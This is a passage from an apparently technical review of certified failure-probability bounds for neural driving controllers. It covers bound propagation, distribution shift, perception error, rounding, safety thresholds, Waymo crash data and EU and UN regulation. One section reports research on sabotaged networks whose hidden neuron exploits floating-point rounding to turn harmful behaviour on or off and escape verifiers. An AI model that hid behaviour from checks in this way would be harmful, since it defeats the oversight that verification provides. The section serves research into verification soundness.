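Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, include the feedback that the steering study leaves out. They divide a scene into objects and compute how each object's movement can change each pixel, which gives a pair of linear bounds on every pixel. CROWN propagates these bounds through the controller, and a model of the motion then gives the possible next states, which determine the next set of images.

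The controllers have six layers and take colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers. The tasks are balancing a pole on a cart, controlling a pendulum and swinging a two-link arm. According to Estornell and colleagues, earlier methods could not compute such a set for the cart or the arm even one step ahead. Their method gives useful sets for several steps, but the sets become looser with each step. Larger images also generally gave looser bounds, but each image size had its own trained controller, so differences in the controllers' behaviour may be the cause.

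Several steps are far fewer than the 55 in the cruise control problem. Computing the image bounds for the arm took 26 seconds at the largest size, so repeating that for a million cells would take about ten months per time step on the same computer. The method also needs a scene made of separate objects whose movements follow known formulas, which suits a two-link arm on a plain background much better than a street.

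### The size of real driving models

The largest network in the steering study has 101,888 ReLUs, slightly fewer than the roughly 107,000 in its teacher. The teacher follows the design of PilotNet, a steering network that NVIDIA researchers described in 2016. Current driving models are much larger. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, an open model released in January 2026, has 10 billion parameters, and NVIDIA offers it as a teacher for smaller models that run in cars. Manufacturers seldom publish the size of the models in their cars.

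The steering study gives no evidence that CROWN's bounds would stay tight on a model like Alpamayo. Alpamayo is a transformer with more than 100,000 times as many parameters as the small vision transformers that α,β-CROWN already had difficulty verifying in the 2026 competition. Size alone doesn't rule out verification, though, as the classifier with 138 million parameters in the same competition showed.

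### Smaller networks and training for tighter bounds

Distilling a large model into a smaller one reduces the computation each bound takes, but the certificate covers only the small network, so that network has to drive the car, and it may drive worse. On the arterial road, the distilled networks needed larger input images than on the highway to pass their driving tests. Shrinking them didn't tighten the bounds there either, and for fog, smaller networks had wider bounds. Ghalan and colleagues made 16 more mixed-trained networks in two widths, and none passed a stricter driving test. They attribute this to the road, whose sharpest bends have about half the radius of the highway's. They advise widening a network rather than deepening it or enlarging its input images.

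Shen and Chou make tight bounds part of the training goal. To the usual measure of error they add a penalty

λ · log(1 + V),

where V is the total width of the computed reachable sets over a run and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training starts with one-step predictions and gradually lengthens them, because very large sets make early training unstable. For a drone and a robot that pushes a block, the reachable sets became much tighter and performance fell only slightly. This option is open to a manufacturer but not to an outside assessor, who has to take the network as it is. The penalty also shrinks all reachable sets alike, whether or not they are anywhere near a failure.

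### Measuring the slack

Any harmful input that a search finds gives a lower bound on the worst case, as the fog patterns did in the steering study. As with failure probabilities, this lower bound shows how much a better verifier could tighten the upper bound.

Random samples can serve the same purpose, though they tend to exaggerate the slack. Shen and Chou analysed six linked drones with 72 state variables and computed position ranges that were on average 1.37 times as wide as the ranges in 100,000 samples. With so many variables, the samples almost certainly missed some extreme states, so the true excess is probably smaller. This is encouraging for a system of that size, but the analysis covers only two seconds of flight (100 steps of 0.02 seconds).

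### Giving up certainty for tightness

PT-LiRPA, a method by Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, runs the network on random inputs and records the smallest and largest value at each neuron. CROWN then draws its lines over these narrower ranges. In their small example, where the output's true range is −33 to 18.9, this raises the lower bound from −42 to −34.4 and barely changes the upper bound.

The sampled ranges may miss extreme values, so the result is no longer certain. The simpler version guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the bounds hold for all but a small fraction of inputs. That is little help if crashes occupy an even smaller fraction. The stronger version covers every input by adding a safety margin to each range. At the lower end, the margin is

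(Y2 − Y1)/((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

where Y1 and Y2 are the two smallest sampled values, a is an estimate of how the values thin out near the extreme, and p is the accepted chance of error.

PT-LiRPA certified image classifiers against input changes up to 3.6 times as large as those CROWN could certify. On two sets of competition problems, α,β-CROWN left 8 of 96 undecided. With the sampled ranges, it left none undecided and took less than a third of the time. Marzari and colleagues put the confidence in these answers at 99% or more.

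Higher confidence makes the bounds looser, however. For small p, the denominator is close to a·p, so making p ten times smaller makes the margin about ten times larger. On one digit-recognition network, PT-LiRPA's bounds became looser than those of ordinary α-CROWN once 1 − p exceeded 99.5%. But p is the chance of error at only one end of one neuron's range. By the paper's formula, the confidence for a network with m neurons is 1 − 2mp. With 1,024 neurons, an overall confidence of 99% requires 1 − p to be about 99.9995%, far above the 99.5% at which PT-LiRPA lost its advantage. This is hard to reconcile with the gains that the paper reports at 99% for whole networks.

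A bound on a crash probability would make the problem worse because it combines the verdicts on many cells. If each of a million cells had a 1% chance of a wrong verdict, about 10,000 verdicts could be wrong. Keeping the chance of any error below 1% would mean limiting each cell's chance of a wrong verdict to one in 100 million, which would require larger margins.

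## Second disagreement: whether a bound on a model holds for the car

A tight bound can still be wrong for the car, because the proof covers only a mathematical model. The proof assumes that scenarios occur as often as the distribution p specifies, that the vehicle and other drivers behave as the model predicts, that the sensors produce the readings the model predicts, and that the car's computer does the same arithmetic as the verifier. A small error in any of these assumptions can make the proved bound false for the car.

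### The scenario distribution

In the toy example, the spare gap is normally distributed with a mean of 10 metres and a standard deviation of 2, and the failure probability is 0.000108. Suppose an exact method certifies a bound of 0.00011. If the mean on real roads is 9.9 metres instead of 10, the failure probability is 0.00013 and the bound is false. CROWN's looser bound of 0.00052 still holds because it is above the new failure probability.

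A simple correction restores the guarantee. The *total variation distance* between p and the real distribution q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same set of scenarios:

TV(p, q) = max over all sets A of |p(A) − q(A)|.

Suppose this distance is at most ε. Every failure lies in the outer approximation S′, so

q(S) ≤ q(S′) ≤ p(S′) + ε.

Adding ε to the certified bound is therefore enough, but it can make the bound much larger. Moving the mean gap by 10 centimetres gives a total variation distance of 0.02, which raises the bound from 0.00052 to 0.0205, about 40 times as high. Nearly all of that 0.02 comes from ordinary gaps of around 10 metres, where the car is safe under either distribution.

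No smaller correction would always be valid. Suppose 2% of real drives take place on black ice, p leaves these drives out, and all of them end in failure. The two distributions then differ by at most 0.02, and the real failure probability is just over 2%.

A bound of one in a million would require an even smaller ε, which nobody could establish from data. If two distributions are that close, every event has nearly the same probability under both, including common events such as rain. Measuring the frequency of a common event with a typical error of one in a million can take 250 billion independent drives.

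If traffic is random at every step, an error of ε per step can change the failure probability by up to Tε over T steps. Katz and colleagues proved a bound of 0.0605 for aircraft over 40 seconds. If their probabilities for the pilot and the other aircraft were off by 0.01 each second, the corrected bound would be 0.46.

A limit on the *ratio* of the two distributions raises the bound much less. If q(x) is at most K·p(x) throughout S′, then q(S′) is at most K·p(S′). In the toy example, K is 1.28 for all gaps above zero (smaller ones are too rare to matter), so the bound rises only to 0.00067. K is hard to establish because it has to hold for the dangerous scenarios, which appear least often in traffic recordings.

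### A bound for many distributions at once

Another option is to prove a bound for a whole family of distributions. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) does this for all distributions with a given mean and covariance (how much the variables vary and how they vary together).

The method uses *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance. Each scenario is assigned a loss, which is positive if the car fails. CVaR at level a is the average loss over the worst fraction a of scenarios. If this average is zero or less, the failure probability is at most a, because if it were higher, every scenario in the worst fraction would be a failure and the average would be positive. *Worst-case* CVaR is the highest CVaR that any distribution in the family can produce, so if it is zero or less, the failure probability is at most a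 for every distribution in the family.

To compute it, Kishida describes the network with quadratic conditions. For example, a ReLU with input z and output r satisfies r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r(r − z) = 0. A solver combines these conditions to show that the loss never exceeds some quadratic function of the network's input. The worst-case CVaR of a quadratic function depends only on the input's mean and covariance, so the calculation requires no other information about the distribution.

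This protection makes the bound much looser. Suppose the toy car fails whenever g is below 6 metres, which is two standard deviations below the mean. For a normal distribution, the probability is 0.023. If only the mean and standard deviation are known, the best possible bound for a threshold k standard deviations below the mean is

1/(1 + k²),

which is 0.2 for k = 2. A bound of one in a million needs k to be about 1,000, so the average gap would have to be two kilometres longer than the critical one.

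Kishida's closed-loop test is small, with two state variables, three hidden neurons and a single time step. In another test, a network classified images of the handwritten digit 6, with inputs drawn from six distributions that had the same mean and covariance. The network made no errors on normally distributed inputs but misclassified 5.7% of those from Student's t-distribution, which produces extreme values more often. The mean and covariance are also estimates, and Kishida advises considering the size of the dataset when choosing the level a.

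### The vehicle and the traffic

Errors in the vehicle model matter just as much. If the toy car travels half a metre further than the model predicts, perhaps because the road is wet, its failure probability rises from 0.00011 to 0.00026.

A verifier can allow for this by letting the next state lie anywhere within a distance D of the model's prediction, though someone still has to measure D on the real car. The certificate then covers every car that stays within D, but the bound is looser. In the toy example, the bound computed using CROWN's constant, y ≤ 3, rises from 0.023 to 0.040 when the verifier allows for an extra half metre.

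*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) verifies a one-tenth-scale racing car using a model whose tyres never slip. At the model's steady speed of 2.4 metres per second, a turn at the full steering angle of 15 degrees has a radius of 1.7 metres and requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.35. A dry floor would normally provide this, but on a dusty one the car might slide, and the proof doesn't cover sliding.

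Other drivers are harder to model than tyres because they may react differently to a self-driving car than to the human drivers in the recordings.

### Joining a statistical error bound to a proof

No practical formula predicts exactly what a camera will record in a given situation. Geng and colleagues avoid the need for one by bounding the errors of the perception network statistically and proving the rest. Their racing car measures distances with a laser scanner (*lidar*), and a neural network with a filter estimates its position and heading relative to a reference path. The errors are largest near the corner of the track, so the method sets a separate limit for each region:

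1. Simulate many runs and record the largest perception error of each run in each region.
2. Use conformal prediction, which ranks the runs by these errors, to choose limits that a new run will exceed with a total probability of at most 5%.
3. Compute every state that the car could reach if its errors took any values within the limits.

The car can leave the computed sets only if a perception error exceeds its limit. Such an error occurs in at most 5% of runs, so the car stays inside the sets in at least 95% of runs.

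For the racing car, the sets stayed 21 centimetres away from the walls for five seconds, so the failure probability in the model is at most 5%. In 2,000 test runs, the errors stayed within the limits 97.5% of the time. An earlier method, whose limits depend on time instead of position, gave a distance of 20 centimetres. The computation took about 212 hours. The car's controller is a simple rule that always steers fully left or fully right, not a neural network.

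The second test does have a neural controller. In Mountain Car, a standard benchmark, an underpowered car has to gain momentum to climb a hill, and a network estimates the car's position from blurred images. Dividing the positions into seven regions made the computed sets about 21% smaller than the best result with time-based limits, but took five times as long. The calibration runs had the same blur, so the guarantee covers that blur but not worse blur.

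Mixing statistics and proof in this way leaves a guarantee of the form

μ ≤ η + B,

where η is the probability that a perception error exceeds its limit during a drive, and B is a certified bound for drives in which none does. In the racing-car test, B is zero and η is 5%.

More proof cannot reduce η. With N calibration runs, the conformal method cannot guarantee less than 1/(N + 1) per region. For nine regions and the 1,000 runs that Geng and colleagues used to set their limits, the minimum total is about 0.9%. If none of the study's 4,000 simulated runs hit a wall, the rule of three alone gives an upper bound of 0.075%, much lower than 5%. Unlike the simulated runs, the proof covers every starting position in the chosen area and every sequence of errors within the limits, however rare.

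### Taxiing in the dark

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues replace the sensor and the perception network with a table of how often the network produces each output in each situation. The table, the controller and a vehicle model together define a random process with a finite number of states, and existing software can compute its failure probability.

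They applied this to TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading from images of a taxiway. TaxiNet put the heading in the correct range for 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead in the dark, the network output a heading to one side 621 times and the correct heading 499 times.

The table below gives the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line, or turns too far from it, over two periods of 20 steps each. These are the worst results for aircraft that start centred and straight at least 90% of the time.

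| Lighting | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The last figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. A manufacturer that pooled its data could therefore get the probability badly wrong even if the proof is correct.

In a simulated racing car, the failure probability was 6.9% for four right turns in a row and 33.8% for four left turns. For longer routes, Watson and colleagues prove a rule: if every section has a failure probability of at most ε, and the conditions for this still hold at the end of each section, then k sections have a failure probability of at most

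1 − (1 − ε)^k.

If the failure probability is at most 1% per bright period, it is at most 18% after 20 bright periods. For any mixture of bright and dark periods, the lowest proven bound is 30.6% per period, which gives a bound of 77% after four periods.

These figures are not certified bounds for the real aircraft, because the frequencies in the table are estimates. In one situation, the network never gave a particular wrong answer in about 240 bright images, so the model assigns that mistake a probability of zero. By the rule of three, its true rate could be around 1%. The model also draws a new perception error at every step, whereas a real camera may make the same mistake for as long as the lighting stays the same. Watson and colleagues say readers should take the probabilities "with a grain of salt". Replacing the estimates with confidence intervals would address the uncertainty in the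 frequencies, but not the errors that persist from step to step.

### Assuming that a generator covers every image

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, train a second network to generate the camera image for a given state. A few extra inputs represent differences in lighting and surroundings, and a verifier checks the controller for every value of these inputs. The method does this for N random starting states. If all of them pass, then with confidence 1 − δ the failure probability is at most

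√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

For 1,000 starting states and 95% confidence, that is 4.3%. The exact binomial formula would give 0.3% from the same result.

The proof assumes that every real image lies within a fixed distance of some image that the generator can produce. For their test with a small car in a miniature city, Ma and colleagues adapted their generator with 400 hand-labelled images. That may be enough to make the generated images realistic, but no finite set of images can confirm the assumption, because the next real image may lie farther than that distance from anything the generator can produce.

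### The arithmetic of the deployed network

Most verifiers analyse a network with exact real numbers, but the car's computer rounds after every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, whereas 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The order of operations also matters, because 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

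*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted the proofs of two verifiers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proved that a verification method can be sound for exact arithmetic and still miss outputs that the deployed network can produce.

They also built networks that exploit this gap. A hidden neuron computes a sum like the one above, and its result switches harmful behaviour on or off. One of these networks recognised 98.11% of handwritten digits in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another recognised 0.11% when a graphics processor handled one image at a time and 98.11% when the same processor handled ten at a time. Each of the ten verifier set-ups in the study, including three with β-CROWN, missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks.

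These networks were sabotaged, and ordinary ones behave much better. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for false certificates in three normally trained image classifiers that use 32-bit numbers, and found none for changes of the size that such tests usually allow. Murray then added a million to the output of every neuron in one layer and subtracted the effect in the next. In exact arithmetic the two steps almost cancel, and accuracy on handwritten digits hardly changed, but 24 of the 9,549 certified images now had false certificates.

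For a driving network trained without sabotage, rounding is probably the smallest of the four problems. If rounding changed the toy controller's output by 0.001, the car would travel 2 millimetres further and its failure probability would rise by less than 1%. Rounding can be a bigger problem if someone has sabotaged the network, or if the network runs in the shorter number formats that some AI chips use to save time and power.

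Several fixes exist:

- **Add a margin for rounding.** Murray's method computes how far rounding can move the outputs and certifies an image only if the network's answer wins by more than that. On handwritten digits, this lowered the share of certified images from 95.7% to 95.5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it fell from 46% to 19%, and measurements in 64-bit arithmetic brought it back up to 33%. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified nothing.
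- **Fix the order of operations.** Szász and colleagues show that bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules. *TAO* (2025) notes that libraries which make results reproducible cost speed and engineering effort.
- **Use fixed-point numbers.** These have a set number of digits after the point, so the order of additions doesn't matter unless a result is too large to store. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) tries to prevent such overflows by keeping the network's internal values within a safe set.
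- **Verify the program itself.** Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% and a wrong one for 3%, so this option isn't ready for a driving network.

### What testing avoids

Sampling in a simulator has the first three weaknesses too. The scenarios come from an assumed distribution, a vehicle model computes the car's motion, and the sensor data are simulated. Norden and colleagues, for example, estimated OpenPilot's failure rate for a car without radar. Running more simulated drives narrows the confidence interval for the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the real car's failure rate.

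| | Certified bound | Sampling in a simulator | Road testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario distribution | Assumed | Assumed | Real, for the roads and period of the test |
| Vehicle and traffic | Formulas | Simulated | Real |
| Sensors | Often left out, or bounded from data | Simulated | Real |
| Arithmetic | Usually exact numbers | The car's own, if its software runs on the same hardware | The car's own |

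Road testing avoids most of these problems but takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock call for 275 million miles without a death, which would take their hundred-car fleet about twelve and a half years. If the manufacturer updates the software during that time, the record combines miles from different versions. It also covers only the places where the cars drove.

Road data can also test a certificate's assumptions. A car can compare its predicted and actual positions several times a second, and engineers can check its camera estimates against a more accurate sensor. A single error beyond the assumed limit shows the assumption is wrong, usually long before a crash would. Ruling out such errors is much harder, because the rule of three applies to η as it does to crashes.

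## Third disagreement: whether a loose upper bound is enough for a safety claim

Even if a bound's assumptions hold for the real car, the bound may be ten or a hundred times the true failure probability. Researchers disagree about whether such a loose bound is useful, and the answer depends largely on what they want to use it for.

### Passing a threshold

A safety claim usually has the form "μ is at most τ", where τ is a limit that a regulator or manufacturer sets. Any valid upper bound U at or below τ proves the claim, because

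μ ≤ U ≤ τ.

The distance between μ and U plays no part in the argument.

The toy controller's upper bounds came from adding up the probabilities of the scenarios that a verifier could not prove safe. If τ = 0.01, the bound of 0.0050 supports the safety claim, even though it is 46 times the true value. The cruder bound of 0.023 leaves the claim undecided, because only a lower bound above τ could show that the car is unsafe. The controller's lower bound is 0.000096, so it would certainly break a limit of 0.00005.

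A bound can exceed the true failure probability μ by a factor of up to τ/μ and still stay within the limit τ. For this controller, that factor is about 93 with a limit of 0.01. With a limit of 0.001 it is about 9, and the engineers need a bound about as tight as 0.00052, which took two cuts. A car that barely meets its limit needs an almost exact bound, so loose bounds are useful mainly for cars that are much safer than the limit requires.

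With a threshold, testers also know when they can stop. Arief asks whether they can terminate early if an overestimate is allowed, and they can if the bound is certified. PV, the program that splits inputs, computed an upper bound of 2.92% for one of the aircraft networks after ten seconds, which is enough if the threshold is 3%. If the threshold is 1%, PV's lower bound of 1.12% after an hour shows that the network exceeds it.

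Stopping early is riskier with a statistical bound than with a proof. Suppose testers plan to stop as soon as their 95% bound reaches τ, and the car's true failure probability is just above τ. They wrongly pass the car if the first 3/τ runs are clean, which happens 5% of the time. If exactly one of those runs fails, they can continue to 4.7/τ runs in total and pass the car if no other run fails, which adds 2.6 percentage points to the chance of a wrong pass. Each further check adds more. Sequential testing methods correct for this but require more runs. A proof needs no such correction, however often the testers check its progress.

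### Two kinds of mistake

Testers can pass a dangerous car or fail to pass a safe one. Point estimates lead to both mistakes. A sound bound whose assumptions hold leads only to the second, but it does so often if it is loose. People who prefer estimates and people who prefer bounds disagree partly about how bad it is to fail to pass a safe car.

By Waymo's own analysis, its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week and prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. Keeping a fleet that large and safe off the road for six months while analysts tighten a bound would therefore result in about 23 more serious-injury crashes. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 such crashes per million miles. If the fleet were instead twice as dangerous as human drivers, it would cause about 0.84 extra crashes a week, roughly the same rate at which the actual fleet prevents them.

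Beyond that point, the two mistakes differ in how much harm they can do. Even a perfect car can't prevent more than the 0.21 crashes per million miles that humans have, but a bad one could crash at many times that rate before anyone withdrew it. Insisting on a bound is therefore more reasonable for a new system with no record than for one that has already driven 271 million driverless miles.

### From risk per scenario to risk per mile

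A limit of 0.01 per scenario means little until someone counts the scenarios. The conversion is

failures per mile = scenarios per mile × μ.

If the toy scenario comes up once every 100 miles, the car meets it 10,000 times in a million miles. A limit of 0.01 then allows 100 failures per million miles. The bound of 0.00052, or about one in 1,900, allows 5.2, and the true rate gives about 1.1. Waymo's human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so even this bound would not show that the car injures people less often than human drivers do.

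A loose upper bound might be enough if most failures are harmless. If engineers can show that at most one failure in ten injures anyone, the bound on injury crashes falls to 0.52 per million miles, well below the benchmark. They would need separate evidence for that fraction, though it's plausible that many failures are minor. In 41% of the Waymo crashes that did not involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile an hour.

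The count and the probability μ must also refer to the same kind of event. If the scenario distribution covers all car-following, hard braking is rare in it, so μ is small. Multiplying that μ by the number of hard-braking events would count their rarity twice and make the car look much safer than it is.

Some official targets use hours instead of miles. A footnote in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative figure of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 for American drivers. Suppose traffic ahead brakes hard once an hour and one failure in ten kills someone. Even if the whole allowance went to this one hazard, μ would have to be at most one in a million. Badings and colleagues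 certified a probability that low, but for systems with two or three state variables.

### A budget for several hazards

The probability that at least one of several failures happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so upper bounds on each failure can be added to give an upper bound on the total. Rates per mile add in the same way. A manufacturer can therefore set a limit on the total, give each hazard a share, and have a different team bound each one.

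The numbers in this example are invented. The budget is 0.1 serious crashes per million miles, about half of Waymo's human benchmark.

| Hazard | Encounters per million miles | Certified bound per encounter | Bound per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard | 2,000 | 0.00001 | 0.02 |
| Another car cuts in | 5,000 | 0.000004 | 0.02 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 500 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
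| Total | | | 0.09 |

The total is within the budget. The sum is still an upper bound if the hazards aren't independent, for example if fog makes all three worse at once. A crash that involves both a cut-in and hard braking is counted twice, which can only make the total too high.

Point estimates can be added too, but their sum is another estimate that may be too low. Confidence bounds can also be added, but with less confidence in the total. If each of the three bounds holds with 95% confidence, the confidence that all three hold is only guaranteed to be at least 85%. Restoring 95% overall requires 98.3% for each hazard, which raises the bound after n clean runs from 3.0/n to 4.1/n. Certified bounds avoid this increase, although the encounter counts in the second column usually come from traffic data and reintroduce some statistical uncertainty.

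The table also shows that tightening the pedestrian bound would help most. Halving it frees 0.025 of the budget, while halving either of the others frees only 0.01. Loose bounds become a bigger problem as the number of hazards grows. With 30 hazards, the average share is 0.0033, and a single bound that is much too loose can use up the whole budget.

The total covers only the hazards on the list. LAV's testers found its unexplained stops only by running it, and a budget drawn up in advance could easily have left out a fault like that.

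### Comparing cars, and comparing them with people

The Deep IS team is right that upper bounds alone are of little use for ranking designs. Upper and lower bounds together can sometimes show which of two designs is safer. The toy controller's failure probability lies between 0.000096 and 0.00052, so a rival with a lower bound above 0.00052 is certainly more likely to fail.

An upper bound isn't an estimate of harm either. An insurer who set premiums from the total of 0.09 might charge many times too much. A manufacturer who used the table to choose which hazard to fix first might pick the one with the loosest analysis instead of the one that hurts the most people.

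An upper bound proves that a car is safer than human drivers only if it is below the human rate. The total of 0.09 is below the human rate of 0.21, so it would be enough if those three hazards accounted for every serious crash. A total of 0.3 would not show whether the car is safer or less safe than human drivers. Strictly speaking, the comparison also needs a lower bound on the human rate, because that rate is an estimate.

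Road data now support a much stronger safety claim than proofs do, because none of the proofs in the earlier sections covers a complete car in city traffic. Over 271.3 million miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, 95% below the human benchmark of 0.21. These rates imply three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With three crashes, the 95% upper confidence bound on Waymo's rate is 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate. Waymo does not adjust the human figure for serious crashes missing from police records, so the true advantage may be larger.

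The advantage varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 crashes with injuries, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. In front-to-rear crashes, the type closest to the car-following problem, they had 88 compared with 169. (Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so this includes other drivers running into its cars.)

Results can also vary by city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 through 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own crash rates for Austin are far below the human benchmark, but they cover a later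 period and include only crashes with injuries or airbag deployments.

### The case against loose bounds, and the replies

One objection is that a rule requiring proof would keep good cars off the road. In the steering study, a network kept the car in its lane in fog and at night on the arterial road, but the verifier did not certify it. Such a rule could also lead manufacturers to use small networks that are easy to verify but drive worse. Zhao and colleagues describe a related problem with an onboard system that judges whether a crash is still avoidable. The system should lean towards caution, but if it's too cautious, it may brace for an impact that it could have avoided.

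Defenders of bounds can answer that a regulator need not reject a car just because a verifier has not shown that it meets the safety target. The manufacturer can run the analysis for longer, restrict where the car may drive, or offer other evidence. It can also make the car keep more distance, which lowered the toy controller's bound sharply. But longer gaps invite other drivers to cut in, which may increase other risks in the failure budget and offset part of that gain.

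The other objection is that the word "certified" can make people trust a narrow result too much. The low-sun certificate in the steering study covers only one network's steering, at 20 miles an hour with no other traffic. People may also mistake an upper bound for an estimate and conclude that the toy car fails in 0.5% of scenarios, when the true figure is about 0.01%.

This seems to me the more serious problem, since more computation doesn't fix it. But it isn't unique to proofs, because "no failures in 1,000 simulations" also sounds better than it is. It helps to state the claim with its conditions, including the vehicle model and the scenario distribution.

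### Safety cases and technical standards

A *safety case* is a set of claims about a whole car's safety, with arguments and evidence for them. A certified bound could support one claim, for example that the car causes at most 0.02 serious rear-end crashes per million miles within its *operational design domain* (the roads, weather and traffic its makers designed it for). The claim would also need separate evidence for the encounter rate and the vehicle model.

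Waymo, for example, bases its claim that a software version is "safe enough" on a safety case completed before release, then uses crash statistics as a check afterward.

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that remain when nothing in the car has malfunctioned, such as a camera blinded by the sun. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the standard has the qualitative goal of minimising unsafe scenarios, both known and unknown, so it gives no τ to compare a bound with. They suggest measuring the share of required scenarios that a car has passed, with authorities choosing the pass mark. This share counts common and rare scenarios equally, whereas a bound on μ weights them by probability.

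Two newer documents extend the argument. ISO/PAS 8800 applies it to AI components, and UL 4600 applies it to autonomous products as a whole. Ghalan and colleagues say that all these standards rely on engineers being able to list the ways a system might fail, which is hardest for the end-to-end networks that drive best. They propose bound propagation as evidence for a safety case, and say that the car industry has barely begun to use it. It is also unclear how much of a manufacturer's own verification work would count towards certification, as Zhao and colleagues noted in 2022.

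### What regulators ask for

The EU regulation comes closest to the threshold argument. In the version adopted in 2022, manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria. A footnote suggests 10^-7 deaths per hour but doesn't specify how confident a manufacturer must be of meeting that figure. They may use other metrics and methods if these show that the car poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

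The regulation also contains requirements that have nothing to do with probability. The car must not hit a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has just cut in. It must also avoid a vehicle that does cut in, provided that this vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand and the time to collision is long enough. For cars whose passengers are seated and belted, the required time works out to

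v/12 + 0.25 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. At 60 kilometres an hour, that is 1.64 seconds.

This claim covers every cut-in over a continuous range of speeds and times, so a verifier can prove it but a finite number of tests can't. The bound can't be as loose here, because a single unproved scenario in the range leaves the whole claim unproved. Even so, the regulation doesn't require a proof. Authorities assess the scenarios, the safety concept and the company's safety management, then look at test results, the credibility of the simulators and the arrangements for reporting problems in service. A manufacturer could include a proof in its safety concept, and the authority would weigh it with the other evidence.

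The United Nations has prepared rules for many more countries. Its vehicle regulation forum adopted them in two forms on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, but it was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for countries such as the United States and China. Each of them decides separately whether to adopt it, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

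Both texts require a safety case showing that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Neither relies mainly on numerical limits. In March, a chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, adds that no single validation method is sufficient. Neither account says that the texts require a proven bound or give extra credit for one, and a proof alone would not be enough.

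"Competent and careful" is also a stricter standard than the one in Waymo's crash comparison, which covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo uses a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver when it tests collision avoidance before a release, but it has no crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Still, the upper confidence bound on Waymo's serious-crash rate is a seventh of the average human rate, so its record would meet the standard for serious crashes unless careful drivers have a rate below a seventh of the average.

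Lack of access to the network may be a bigger obstacle to proofs than the wording of the rules. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulators often judge a system's observable behaviour without seeing inside it. An authority without the trained weights would have to trust the manufacturer's calculation. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group consider specific requirements for end-to-end driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs lists Japan's concerns as limited visibility into how these systems decide, results that are hard to reproduce, and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is also revising its voluntary guidance. Possible chapters include safety cases and advanced testing methods, and the public can comment until 31 July 2027.
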